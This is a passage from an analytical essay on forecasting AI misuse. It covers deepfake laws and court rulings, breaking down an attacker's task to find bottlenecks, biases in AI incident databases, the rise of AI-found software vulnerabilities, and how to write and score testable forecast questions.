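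Sexual deepfakes were easier to legislate against, which explains part of the difference. Most states already had a law on sharing intimate images that they could extend, and a ban on fake nudes restricts much less political speech than a ban on fake campaign ads. The number of laws also doesn't measure how well they work. In *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (Axios, 2026), advocates said that platforms were inconsistent about removing images and that victims would probably need lawsuits to get the federal law enforced.

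Legislators were also slow, with most states waiting at least five years to act after Deeptrace's count and the DeepNude app became public in 2019. Research and law seem to have had different priorities. Machine-learning researchers mostly worked on faces and did little work on intimate imagery, while legislators, once they acted, did more about intimate imagery than about elections.

### What alarm can cost

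A law passed in alarm may not survive in court. California's governor signed AB 2839 in September 2024, banning certain deceptive election material for 120 days before a vote and, in some cases, 60 days after it. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued the same day. Two weeks later, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" that got in the way of humour. He accepted that deepfakes pose significant risks, but in August 2025 he blocked the law permanently for violating the right to free speech. He also stopped California from enforcing a companion law against two platforms that had sued, because it conflicted with federal rules on online services.

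California appealed the ruling on AB 2839. In the meantime, Axios reports, the state has turned to rules requiring disclosure of AI-made images in general. A court also struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law, and the state has since passed one against using people's likenesses in ads without their consent. Both states spent time and legal fees on laws they couldn't use, though other legislatures may have learned from the rulings what to avoid.

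Warnings about deepfakes can also make people doubt real videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested this in two survey experiments published in 2022. The warnings didn't help people spot fake political videos, but they made people more likely to think real ones were fake. The liar's dividend depends on this kind of doubt. The experiments measured what people believed shortly after a warning, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or whether years of headlines have lowered trust in news or elections. To find that out, researchers would have to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the fakes, which is hard because both have become more common at the same time.

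The loss to research is harder to measure. Raza claims that extra work on voice fraud, intimate imagery or private messaging would prevent more harm than the same work on public figures. That is likely if detectors for those uses can be made to work, but nobody has shown that they can. Faster removal of images or bank delays on suspicious payments might help some victims more than any detector.

### When a vivid case helps

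Kuran and Sunstein thought some cascades were beneficial. They wrote that campaigns built on striking cases often do good by "overcoming public torpor" about long-ignored problems.

Sexual deepfakes are a good example. In late 2023, students at a New Jersey high school passed around fake nudes of their classmates. Soon afterwards, a fake explicit image of Taylor Swift got more than 45 million views on X. Route Fifty's *Deepfake porn* (2024) says cases like these put pressure on legislators, and the surge in state laws began that year. Statistics about the same harm had been available since 2019 but had led to only a handful of laws.

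The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the publicity was responsible. Image tools had also become much easier to use by 2024, so legislators were responding to a bigger problem as well as a more famous one. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who represents victims of online abuse, gave a more specific reason in The Markup's *With AI, Anyone Can Be a Victim of Nonconsensual Porn* (2024). People at first blamed victims of revenge porn for taking or sharing the pictures. With deepfakes, she said, "the only thing they did was have a body", and policymakers could see that it might happen to anyone, which one schoolgirl's story conveys much better than a count of 14,678 videos.

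Kuran and Sunstein proposed guarding against harmful cascades by protecting civil servants from sudden public demands and giving everyone easy access to scientific information about risks. Easy access to information has little downside. Protecting civil servants, however, could have left them less responsive to the New Jersey students as well as to exaggerated fears about elections, since public pressure feels much the same to officials whether or not the danger is real.

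A safer approach is for lawmakers to take up a problem because of a vivid case without copying the details of that case into the law. Taylor Swift was an unusual victim, but the Take It Down Act also protects people who aren't famous, and it covers real images as well as fake ones. Texas wrote the form and timing of an imagined attack into its law, but the attacks of 2026 didn't have to match that form or timing.

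## Finding the driver by breaking down the attacker's task

Instead of imagining one attack, as the Texas legislators did, a forecaster can list everything an attacker has to do and ask which parts AI makes easier. Computer security specialists do something similar when they write a threat model, a defender's statement of who will attack, by what means and to what end. For AI misuse, the method has six steps:

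1. List the people who might do it and what each of them wants.
2. Write out everything they have to do, from the first preparations to the harm itself.
3. Record how people already do each of these things without AI, what it costs them, and who tries to stop them.
4. Estimate how much AI changes each part.
5. Find the bottleneck.
6. Check the answer against counts of real incidents.

Much of this comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework assesses the marginal risk of open models, meaning the harm added by models that anyone can download and run. The analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before looking for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst also considers how easily people could defend against the new risk, and writes down the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and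 colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against this framework and found six incomplete. An incomplete study can still be right, as they point out, but it can't show by itself that open models made things worse.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases of their own. The first was fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for non-experts, could be adapted to show a particular person, and often ran on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues called the marginal risk considerable and saw few good defences. The second case was automated searches for software flaws. They rated the marginal risk low because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open model. Anyone could download the models in both cases, so the ratings differed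 because of the other steps between getting a model and causing harm.

### Which step costs the most

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that AI is most dangerous where it eases a bottleneck, meaning a part of an attack that takes a lot of time, money or skill. They drew on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked seven typical kinds of attack. They then used records of past breaches and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, and proposed testing how far an AI model reduces the time and skill each one requires. They compared this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

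The arithmetic is simple. If one step makes up a share s of an attacker's total cost and AI makes that step k times cheaper, then

new total cost / old total cost = 1 − s + s/k

Suppose a propaganda campaign spends 10% of its budget on writing and the rest on accounts and promotion. Making the writing 20 times cheaper would save 9.5% of the budget, and even free writing would save only 10%. If writing took 80% of the budget, the same price drop would save 76%.

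The formula holds only if attackers keep working in the same way. But a large fall in cost can attract people who couldn't afford the attack before, or make a different business profitable, as it did for websites that fill pages with AI text to sell advertising. A forecaster who finds that a step has become nearly free should therefore look for new actors to add to the list.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 challenges. They also found that existing tests concentrated on breaking into systems, while AI looked useful for less studied work too, such as researching targets and avoiding detection. That finding may have lasted better than the score, which is far out of date. They favoured types of attack that AI seemed likely to help with, so their results can't show how much of all cybercrime AI is responsible for.

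### What incident databases leave out

For the final check, a forecaster needs records of what people have actually done. In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google (2024) collected 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most needed little technical skill. Apart from researchers' demonstrations, the team found only two attacks on AI systems themselves, although others may have gone unreported.

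Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at 27%, ahead of making money (21%) and fraud (18%). Harassment accounted for 6%. Anyone who read these figures as a ranking of harms would think political manipulation was about four times as big a problem as harassment.

Counting cases by goal understates some of the abuse. Marchal and colleagues tagged each case with the tactics used, giving 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal. Sexual images of adults appear in 22 of them, but only eight of those are classed as harassment. Half are classed as making money, because people were selling the images or charging to produce them. Cases can also differ greatly in harm, since a single robocall and an app with thousands of users might each be one news story.

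News coverage skews the figures further, as Marchal and colleagues warn, because the press favours sensational cases. Personalised targeting appears in only five of the 249 pairings, which fits the other evidence that it matters little. But that count may be too low, because someone who receives a tailored message usually can't tell that other people got different ones.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database's staff or software then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Suppose 90% of political fakes pass each filter but 50% of fakes made by schoolchildren do. Then 53% of the political fakes end up in the database (0.9⁶) and 1.6% of the schoolchildren's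 fakes do (0.5⁶). If the two were equally common, the political fakes would look 34 times as common in the database.

Other reviews found similar gaps. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public databases, and none includes a child's own account. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, seldom produce a single event to report. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 47% of the incidents in one database were in the United States, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that large, English-speaking AI companies are also overrepresented. The number of reports about an incident is a poor guide to public interest too, because one keen contributor often submits many of them, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025).

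An entry may also record a use of AI without any evidence of its effect. For example, the OECD's AI incident monitor includes an entry titled *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns*. The entry's AI-written explanation calls the harm "realized and ongoing", but gives no evidence that the ads changed anyone's trust or vote. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that editors can't avoid some uncertainty about cause and severity.

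Changes in definition can create false trends. If a database starts to include near misses, its count will rise even if nothing gets worse. Incident counts are therefore more useful for learning how people misuse AI than for ranking harms. If a count conflicts with the analysis of the attacker's task, a forecaster should check whether one of the six filters could explain the difference before trusting either.

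### Why the evidence needs a cut-off date

The method is easy to apply to old forecasts once everyone knows how they turned out. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who also worked on the fault-tree experiments, published a study in which people read about a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups how the war had ended, giving each group a different ending. People who were given an ending thought it was more likely than people who weren't given one, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome.

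This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome, once we know it, as more predictable than it was. To limit it, a test of the six steps should use only evidence that people could have found at the time. The confidence levels in the three tests below are rough judgements, not calculations.

### Cambridge Analytica, March 2018

The main actors were political campaigns, which wanted votes, and a consultancy, which wanted clients. They had to get the data, infer people's personalities, write ads to match, deliver the ads and change people's votes. Campaigns could already do most of this with voter files and ordinary Facebook advertising, without personality scores.

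Three published studies covered the uncertain parts of the attacker's task. The 2013 research on Facebook likes showed that a model could infer personality only roughly. In the 2017 beauty-ad experiment, women who saw ads matched to their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw mismatched ads. Kalla and Broockman's 2017 review estimated that campaign contact in general elections had an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose.

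A forecaster could have combined the last two by supposing that the ads did win some votes, and that matching helped as much with votes as it did with cosmetics, a 54% gain. Matching would then account for 0.54/1.54 of those votes, or 35%, and ordinary advertising for the rest. Even that share is probably too high, because the 54% comes from a comparison with mismatched ads rather than ordinary ones.

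Changing votes was therefore the bottleneck, and matching was probably not the main driver of whatever the ads achieved. Kalla and Broockman had described a better way to choose voters, using early experiments. The privacy harm was much easier to explain, since Facebook had let the quiz app collect data about the friends of people who used it.

The forecaster would have missed how ordinary the firm's tools were, which became clear only from the British regulator's letter in 2020. No one had yet compared personality-matched political ads with good general ones. The forecaster could reasonably have been about 90% confident about the cause of the privacy harm and perhaps 80% confident that personality matching wasn't the main driver of votes. Ruling out any effect on the result of such a close election would have been much harder.

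### GPT-2, February 2019

OpenAI's list of misuses began with things a text generator could write. A list of actors would have begun with people who already needed a lot of cheap writing, including state propagandists, spammers and owners of ad-funded websites.

Writing makes up a much larger share of a junk website owner's costs than of a propagandist's. A propagandist also has to build up accounts and find an audience. The website owner can leave much of that to search engines and pays mainly for articles, so the owner's s is close to 1. By the cost formula, junk websites should therefore benefit more. Clark later noticed that this use was missing from OpenAI's list.

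GPT-2 was too weak and too awkward to use to change much for either group, and the 2018 report on malicious uses had already raised doubts about how well political bots worked. A forecaster could have been about 90% confident that GPT-2 wouldn't cause a surge of effective propaganda within a year. They should have been less confident, perhaps 65%, that advertising would eventually pay for more machine-written text than covert politics did, because that forecast rested on reasoning about costs, with no cases to check it against.

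The method would have helped little with timing. Nothing available in February 2019 showed that a simple chat product would arrive in late 2022. The forecaster would probably also have assumed that AI only writes text, and so missed its later use for persuasive conversations and for fitting articles to an editor's guidelines. Any forecast for 2024 or later needed very wide uncertainty.

### Deepfakes, late 2019

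By late 2019 a forecaster could have compared three uses of deepfakes:

| | Fake nude of an acquaintance | Fake phone call from a boss | Fake video of a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Classmate or former partner | Criminal | Political opponent or foreign government |
| Method without AI | Photo editing, which takes skill | Human impressionist or fake email | Misleading edit or invented quotation |
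| What AI had changed | An app made one in 30 seconds from one photo | A cloned voice may have fooled one firm | One service made a face swap from 250 photos in two days |
| Hardest part left | Very little | Getting one employee to pay | Changing enough votes |

AI had removed the main obstacle only to making fake nudes. Fraudsters still had to get past a company's payment checks, and they could already steal large sums with plain emails. In elections, AI helped people make a fake video but not change votes. The Deeptrace count supported the same ranking.

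The count was misleading about the victims, though. A forecaster who relied on it would have expected them to remain actresses and singers. Breaking down the task gave a better warning here, because an app that needed only one photo could also be used against schoolgirls and colleagues.

A forecaster could have been 95% confident that sexual abuse would remain the most common harmful use of deepfakes for the next few years, and about 85% confident that it would spread widely to private individuals. The evidence on fraud was too thin for more than a guess. A forecaster could reasonably have expected that no deepfake would clearly decide the 2020 US election, but nobody could have ruled out that one well-timed fake would tip a close race.

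The forecaster would probably have missed the AI ads of 2026. The obvious attackers in 2019 were people who wanted to hide, so a list of them might not have included candidates willing to put their own names on a fake. The forecaster would also have had trouble foreseeing that a social network would give its users a tool for undressing people in photos.

### A test written down in advance

Cut-off dates don't remove hindsight bias. A person who knows what happened can still pick the old studies that turned out to matter, and the three cases are famous partly because the original warnings were wrong. The cases show that useful evidence was available, but not how often the method would work.

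The two analyses by Kapoor and colleagues are a fairer test because they date from February 2024. Their warning about sexual images has held up well, given the school scandals that followed. Kapoor and colleagues worried mainly about open models, whose developers can't control how people use them. But people also misused Grok, which xAI did control, so the forecast may have put too much weight on whether a model is open.

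Their low rating for software flaws is harder to judge. They based it on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically.

### 100,000 software flaws

By mid-November 2026, more than 100,000 new software vulnerabilities (flaws that someone could use to attack a system) had been recorded that year. This was more than double the total for 2025, according to Loupia (2026) in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*. The figure comes from VulnCheck, an American security company, which credits AI with finding most of the vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*.

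The steady share does not show that the extra discoveries are harmless. In July, a VulnCheck researcher did tell Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, that AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

But if the total doubles and the share exploited stays constant, the number of exploited flaws also roughly doubles. Cornelißen cites another count, with 48,150 flaws in 2025 and 97,664 by 14 November 2026. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 674 of the first group and 1,367 of the second. Attackers have also had less time to exploit the later flaws, so the second number will probably rise.

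The 1.4% figure depends on which flaws VulnCheck includes. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. Hackread's *The Deadly 1%* reports that VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its list of exploited flaws that year, but only about half were new. The share for 2025 is therefore about 1% without the older flaws and nearly 2% with them.

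Other organisations also found more exploitation, though they disagree about how much:

| Who counted | Flaws published | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, if the share stayed at 1.4% | About doubled | About doubled |
| Cisco Talos | Up 105% in a year | Up 37% in a year |
| Google | Doubled from January to August 2026 | 141 in those eight months, 127 in all of 2025 |

The Talos figures in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) imply that the share of vulnerabilities that were exploited fell by about a third. The Google figures in *Google* (Greig, 2026) work out to 67% more exploited flaws per month than in 2025. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's own estimate of the growth as almost 100%, presumably for a different comparison period. Even the lowest figure,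 37%, is a large increase.

None of this makes discovery the main driver. The number of published flaws has risen for several reasons besides AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) lists cleared backlogs, more security notices on GitHub, and the growing amount of software. More organisations can now issue the official catalogue numbers, which is why Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. Epoch AI (2026) explains that Linux alone added thousands of records after it began numbering its own bug fixes in 2024. If many new records describe minor bugs that no attacker would want, the share of published flaws that attackers exploit falls without anyone being safer.

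Breaking down the attacker's task gives a better idea of the driver. Someone has to find a flaw, an attacker has to work out how to use it, and the target has to be still unprotected when the attack comes. AI can help with the first two. Google's researchers attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers quickly using high-risk flaws, rather than to "a flood of new zero-days" (flaws attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them). They thought attackers might be using AI to compare versions of a program from before and after a fix to see what had changed.

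An incident in February shows how discovery and speed combine. An AI agent run by a security company found a serious flaw in a widely used product. Within four days of the flaw's publication, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups had started by the end of the week. Because the flaw had already been found, the attackers only had to reach customers who hadn't yet installed the fix.

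Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that AI can now find flaws faster than analysts can check them and get them fixed. Installing the fixes also takes people, so patching is the likely bottleneck for defenders. The time between a flaw's publication and its repair is therefore a better measure to watch than the number of published flaws, which may fall just because some analysts were on holiday.

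Publishing a flaw reduces harm if attackers would have found it anyway and most users install the fix in time, but increases harm if attackers learn about the flaw from the announcement and exploit it before users install the fix. A count of exploited flaws can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out the attacks that early discovery prevented. It also gives a flaw that affected three companies the same weight as one that affected 3,000.

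The data on flaws found with AI don't settle the matter either. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* counted 1,061 such flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%. Even an identical rate would show only that attackers are about as likely to exploit AI-found flaws as others, not whether finding them did more good than harm.

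A forecaster could be very confident that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but perhaps 70% confident that faster attacks on known flaws mattered more than secret discoveries, because a skilled attacker's secret discovery may not appear in any database. Kapoor and colleagues assumed in 2024 that defenders would use AI to find flaws and would invest enough in acting on what they found. Defenders do seem to have used AI to find flaws on a huge scale, but the assumption about investment was weaker.

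## Forecast questions that put rival drivers to the test

Breaking down an attacker's task gives a forecaster a guess about the main driver. To test that guess, someone has to turn it into a question that will have a definite answer by a set date, and most public warnings are too vague for that. In April 2024, for example, Hetzner (2024) reported for Fortune on two political consultants who feared that AI could sway a close election. A small shift in votes can change the result of such an election. Joe Biden won three decisive states in 2020 by a total of 44,000 votes, so the electoral college would have tied if just over 22,000 voters in the right places had switched sides. But a warning that AI "could" sway an election can't be proved wrong, whatever the result.

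A testable version might read:

> Which will account for most of the change in the winning margin between 2020 and 2024 in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin: deepfakes, other false claims, ordinary campaigning, or none of these? Five election researchers, named before the vote, will decide by majority on 31 December 2026, using published surveys and experiments.

"Most" means more than half. The date leaves two years for evidence to come out, about as long as it took after the 2016 US election. An interviewee told Tech Brew (2024) that nobody understood that election as people do now until around 2018, after much of the Mueller investigation.

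A "None of these" option covers unlisted causes, such as inflation, and changes with several causes of similar size. Without it, forecasters have to choose a named driver even if they think none of them is the main one. *Based on Meta's 2024 threat disruption reports*, a question that a user called vpsays proposed to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, had this problem. It asked where most AI influence operations aimed at the 2024 US presidential election would come from, and offered Russia, another foreign country or the United States as answers. If Meta reported no such operations, or an even split, none of these answers would be right.

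RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any of Meta's 2023 threat disruption reports indicate* (2023) is a better example to follow. Forecasters had to say whether any of those reports would indicate that someone may have used a language model in an influence operation. The rules named the source and excluded malware that only posed as a language model. The organisers still had to clarify in October that only text counted, because Meta had described a Turkish operation with AI-made profile photos. If the question had covered any use of AI, the answer would have been yes because of those photos, and people could easily have mistaken that for evidence about machine-written propaganda.

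The 135 forecasters gave a 16% chance of yes, and the answer was no. The question measured what Meta found and reported, so "no" was correct even though the misuse was already happening that year. The Russian site DC Weekly had started rewriting articles with OpenAI's technology that September.

### A bet over cocktails

In 2018 a group of AI researchers bet cocktails on whether a deepfake would cause a political scandal by the end of the year. The "yes" camp would win if a deepfake video of a political candidate got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it, according to an IEEE Spectrum report reposted as *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018). The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven’t Destroyed Democracy—Yet* credits the bet to Tim Hwang, who ran an AI ethics programme at Harvard and MIT and has long doubted the threat. Hwang told IEEE Spectrum that the financial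 interest in using the technology seemed obvious, but wondered, "why haven't we seen it yet?"

Metaculus, a website that combines the forecasts of many users, had a very similar question, *Will a "Deepfake" video about a national U.S. political candidate*. On that question, 81 forecasters gave a 20% chance that such a video would get at least 2 million views, and no such video did.

Both versions counted views, which are a poor measure of deception. That April, BuzzFeed published a fake video of Barack Obama, voiced by the comedian Jordan Peele, as a warning about deepfakes. Millions of people watched it, but it can't have deceived many of them, because Peele reveals the trick halfway through. A similar video of a candidate could have made the Metaculus question resolve yes.

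Neither version covered ordinary editing. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* describes a clip of the journalist Jim Acosta, sped up to make his arm movements look more aggressive. The clip didn't need AI or show a candidate, so it didn't affect the bet, but it was the kind of fake people were actually spreading. Another Metaculus question that autumn, *Will the US midterms be hacked?* (AdamK, 2018), drew 63 forecasters, who gave a 45% chance. The answer was also no. The forecasters thought hacking was more than twice as likely as a viral deepfake, but separate yes-or-no questions couldn't show which they expected to do more harm.

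Later Metaculus questions measured other things. *In 2023 will a successful deepfake attempt causing real damage* (2022) required both damage and a front-page story. *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023) depended on a politician in a G20 country blaming a deepfake. *Will Mark Zuckerberg appear before congress prior to April 17?*, asked in spring 2018 during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, measured the political response.

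| Question | Final chance of yes | Outcome | What a yes would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of a 2018 US candidate gets 2 million views | 20% | No | Views |
| Zuckerberg appears before Congress by mid-April 2018 | 66% | Yes | Political pressure |
| Meta's 2023 reports link a language model to an influence operation | 16% | No | Detected use |
| Damaging deepfake makes a front page in 2023 | 75% | Yes | Some damage, and publicity |
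| Politician blames a major defeat on a deepfake before 2025 | 1% | No | A claim about the cause |

None of these questions measured changed votes. *Will there be a major deepfake scandal*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, came closer than the others to measuring deception. It counted a deepfake in the 2024 US presidential campaign only if the deepfake appeared intended to influence the election, reached at least 100,000 voters, and was still believed by many people after fact-checkers had conclusively debunked it. Traders at one point gave this a 26% chance. The threshold for reach was clear enough to exclude the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, which reached an estimated 25,000 voters at most. The threshold for belief was whatever the news media called "many people", and a poll would have been a better source.

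### Scoring a forecast with several answers

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For a question with k possible answers,

Brier score = (p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₖ − oₖ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2, so lower is better. (For yes-or-no questions, some people count only the "yes" term, which halves the score.)

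Suppose a country has a hotline for complaints about deepfakes, and forecasters have to say which use will account for more than half of the growth in complaints over two years. One forecaster is fairly sure it will be election video. Another has no idea and gives each of the four possible answers 25%. Fraud turns out to account for more than half of the growth.

| Possible driver (invented case) | First forecast | Squared error | Second forecast | Squared error |
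|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election video | 70% | 0.49 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Fraud | 10% | 0.81 | 25% | 0.5625 |
| Sexual images | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| None of these | 10% | 0.01 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Brier score | | 1.32 | | 0.75 |

The confident forecaster does much worse than the one who admitted to knowing nothing. If election video had been the answer, the confident forecaster would have scored 0.12 and the other would still have scored 0.75. Over many such questions, this level of confidence gives a better average score than admitting ignorance if the favoured answer is right more than 47.5% of the time.

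Forecasters who exaggerate their confidence should expect a worse score. Someone who believes there is a 70% chance of election video, and 10% for each rival, expects to score 0.48 by saying so (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 1.32), where lower is better. Claiming to be 100% sure raises the expected score to 0.60, because the forecaster would score 2 in the 30% of cases where the answer was something else. This scoring is useful for public warnings because it discourages commentators from exaggerating their certainty, which may otherwise get them more attention.

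A single question can't separate skill from luck, so forecasters need to answer dozens. They also need a reason to take the less familiar answers seriously. In an early paper on synthetic media and finance, the Carnegie Endowment called the current threat low but noted that leading experts disagreed widely about how much it would grow. Anyone who knew about that disagreement had good reason to give fraud more than a very small probability.

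### Which observation would change the forecast most?

When a question takes too long to settle, or is too hard to settle directly, a forecaster can make conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if an earlier event happens and if it doesn't. The two probabilities show how much the forecaster expects to learn from the earlier event.

The choice of events affects which drivers a set of forecasts can test. Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior"* (2023) was about the 2024 presidential election, and forecasters put the probability at 66%. Metaculus paired it with a question about when concern about AI would go mainstream in the United States. Forecasts on that pair could show whether people expected news of AI propaganda to worry the public, but not whether they expected the propaganda to work.

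One way to compare possible early observations is by their value of information, the amount by which each one should reduce uncertainty about the main question:

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

Here p is the current probability that the answer to the main question is yes, and q is the probability that the early event happens. The forecast would move to p₁ if it happened and to p₀ if it didn't. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty:

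H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂ (1 − x)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI-written propaganda will measurably change opinion in some country by 2030. She considers two early signs, with invented probabilities:

| Early sign | Chance it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | VOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms find AI-run accounts with large, real followings | 40% | 60% | 10% | 0.21 |
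| A government admits that AI propaganda swung its election | 1% | 95% | 29% | 0.014 |

The first sign is worth about 15 times as much as the second. The second would be far more dramatic, but it almost certainly won't appear, and she would learn very little from its absence.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to look for early signs that AI might cause human extinction by 2100. Their team at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Each interviewee estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that would change that estimate. The events had to be at least 10% likely, and interviewers usually asked for signs at three successive dates. A conditional tree shows these events as branches leading to the final outcome, and shows how much each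 event raises or lowers the probability of that outcome.

The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle. They asked eight superforecasters how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. Still, the best question overall removed only about 6% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best one from the forecasting sites.

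The study sampled only eight people, who sometimes spent less than a minute on a question. It also measured how much they *expected* to change their minds. Nobody will know whether they do until the events happen or fail to happen, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public set of ten of these questions, runs until July 2100. McCaslin and colleagues also didn't require the events in a tree to be causes. A falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it, and an early sign of AI misuse may be just as useful without showing what drives the misuse.

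In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could find informative questions themselves. They gave eight models 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and asked for an early event that would bear on each one. They then checked how far the betting price moved in the 24 hours around that event. A proposed question too vague to settle scored zero. Stronger models did better, but even the best, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. Newer models have since overtaken all eight and may well do better on this test. For now, there is better evidence for interviewing specialists, although it is more expensive.

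### Three questions for the next two years

For personality-targeted advertising, the long-run question is whether personality data will win campaigns more votes than other kinds of targeting. An experiment with real voters would be the most useful early observation:

> Which of these will gain the most votes per 1,000 people contacted in the first randomised experiment to compare them, published by the end of 2028: ads matched to personality, the best general ad, or the same general ad sent to voters whom earlier tests found persuadable? Or will none of them lead by at least two percentage points?

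The threshold is two points because detecting smaller gains requires much larger surveys. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain in an evenly divided electorate, researchers would have to survey about 9,800 people in each group. For a half-point gain, they would need about 157,000 in each group. If personality matching were the right answer, it would overturn most of the existing evidence, but that's unlikely, so forecasters might learn more from which of the other answers is right.

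The Slovak recording of 2023 came out too late for pollsters to measure its effect. For election deepfakes, then, researchers would have to recruit their voters in advance:

> If a fake recording of a leading candidate reaches at least a tenth of voters in the last week of a national election before the end of 2028, how will support for the candidate change in a panel survey begun before the recording's release? Support could fall at least two points more among people who heard the recording than among similar people who didn't, fall about equally in both groups, or follow neither pattern.

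If the candidate lost as much support among people who never heard the fake recording as among those who did, that would point to another cause, such as a bad debate, although people who never heard the recording might have heard about it. A larger loss among listeners would be strong evidence that fakes can move votes, but not proof, because people who come across a hostile recording may already have been turning against the candidate.

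The language-model question is about whether AI can find an audience as well as write for one:

> Among the covert campaigns that OpenAI reports in 2027 and rates at least 4 out of 6 for reach, how will most have found their audience: through AI-run accounts that built their own followings, through established outlets or politicians, through paid advertising or hijacked accounts, or none of these?

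If OpenAI rated fewer than three campaigns that highly, the answer would also be "None of these". If AI-run accounts ranked first, forecasters should take the warnings about swarms much more seriously. If established outlets ranked first, as in the Iranian case, it would make more sense to look to editors for a defence. The weakness is that OpenAI both chooses which campaigns to report and rates them.

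### Tournaments, premortems and competing hypotheses

The best evidence for any of these practices comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people are scored on their answers to many questions. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a tournament on world events. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training, given to randomly chosen participants, improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. The training included advice on base rates, or how often something has happened in comparable past cases.

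Most of those questions were about whether an event would happen within a few months, not why. In long-range tournaments, questions that run for decades give forecasters almost no chance to learn from their mistakes. Hadshar describes one such tournament from 2022, in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters, spent about five months on existential and catastrophic risks. A tournament on AI misuse could avoid both problems by focusing on rival drivers and using questions that can be settled in two or three years.

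In a premortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, a group imagines that its plan or forecast has already failed and explains why. Someone who expects election deepfakes to be the main problem of 2028 would imagine that they weren't, and write down what happened instead. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than other kinds of criticism did. Lower confidence would help an overconfident group. But the experiment measured confidence rather than accuracy, and a premortem could lead a group that already doubts a correct forecast to abandon it.

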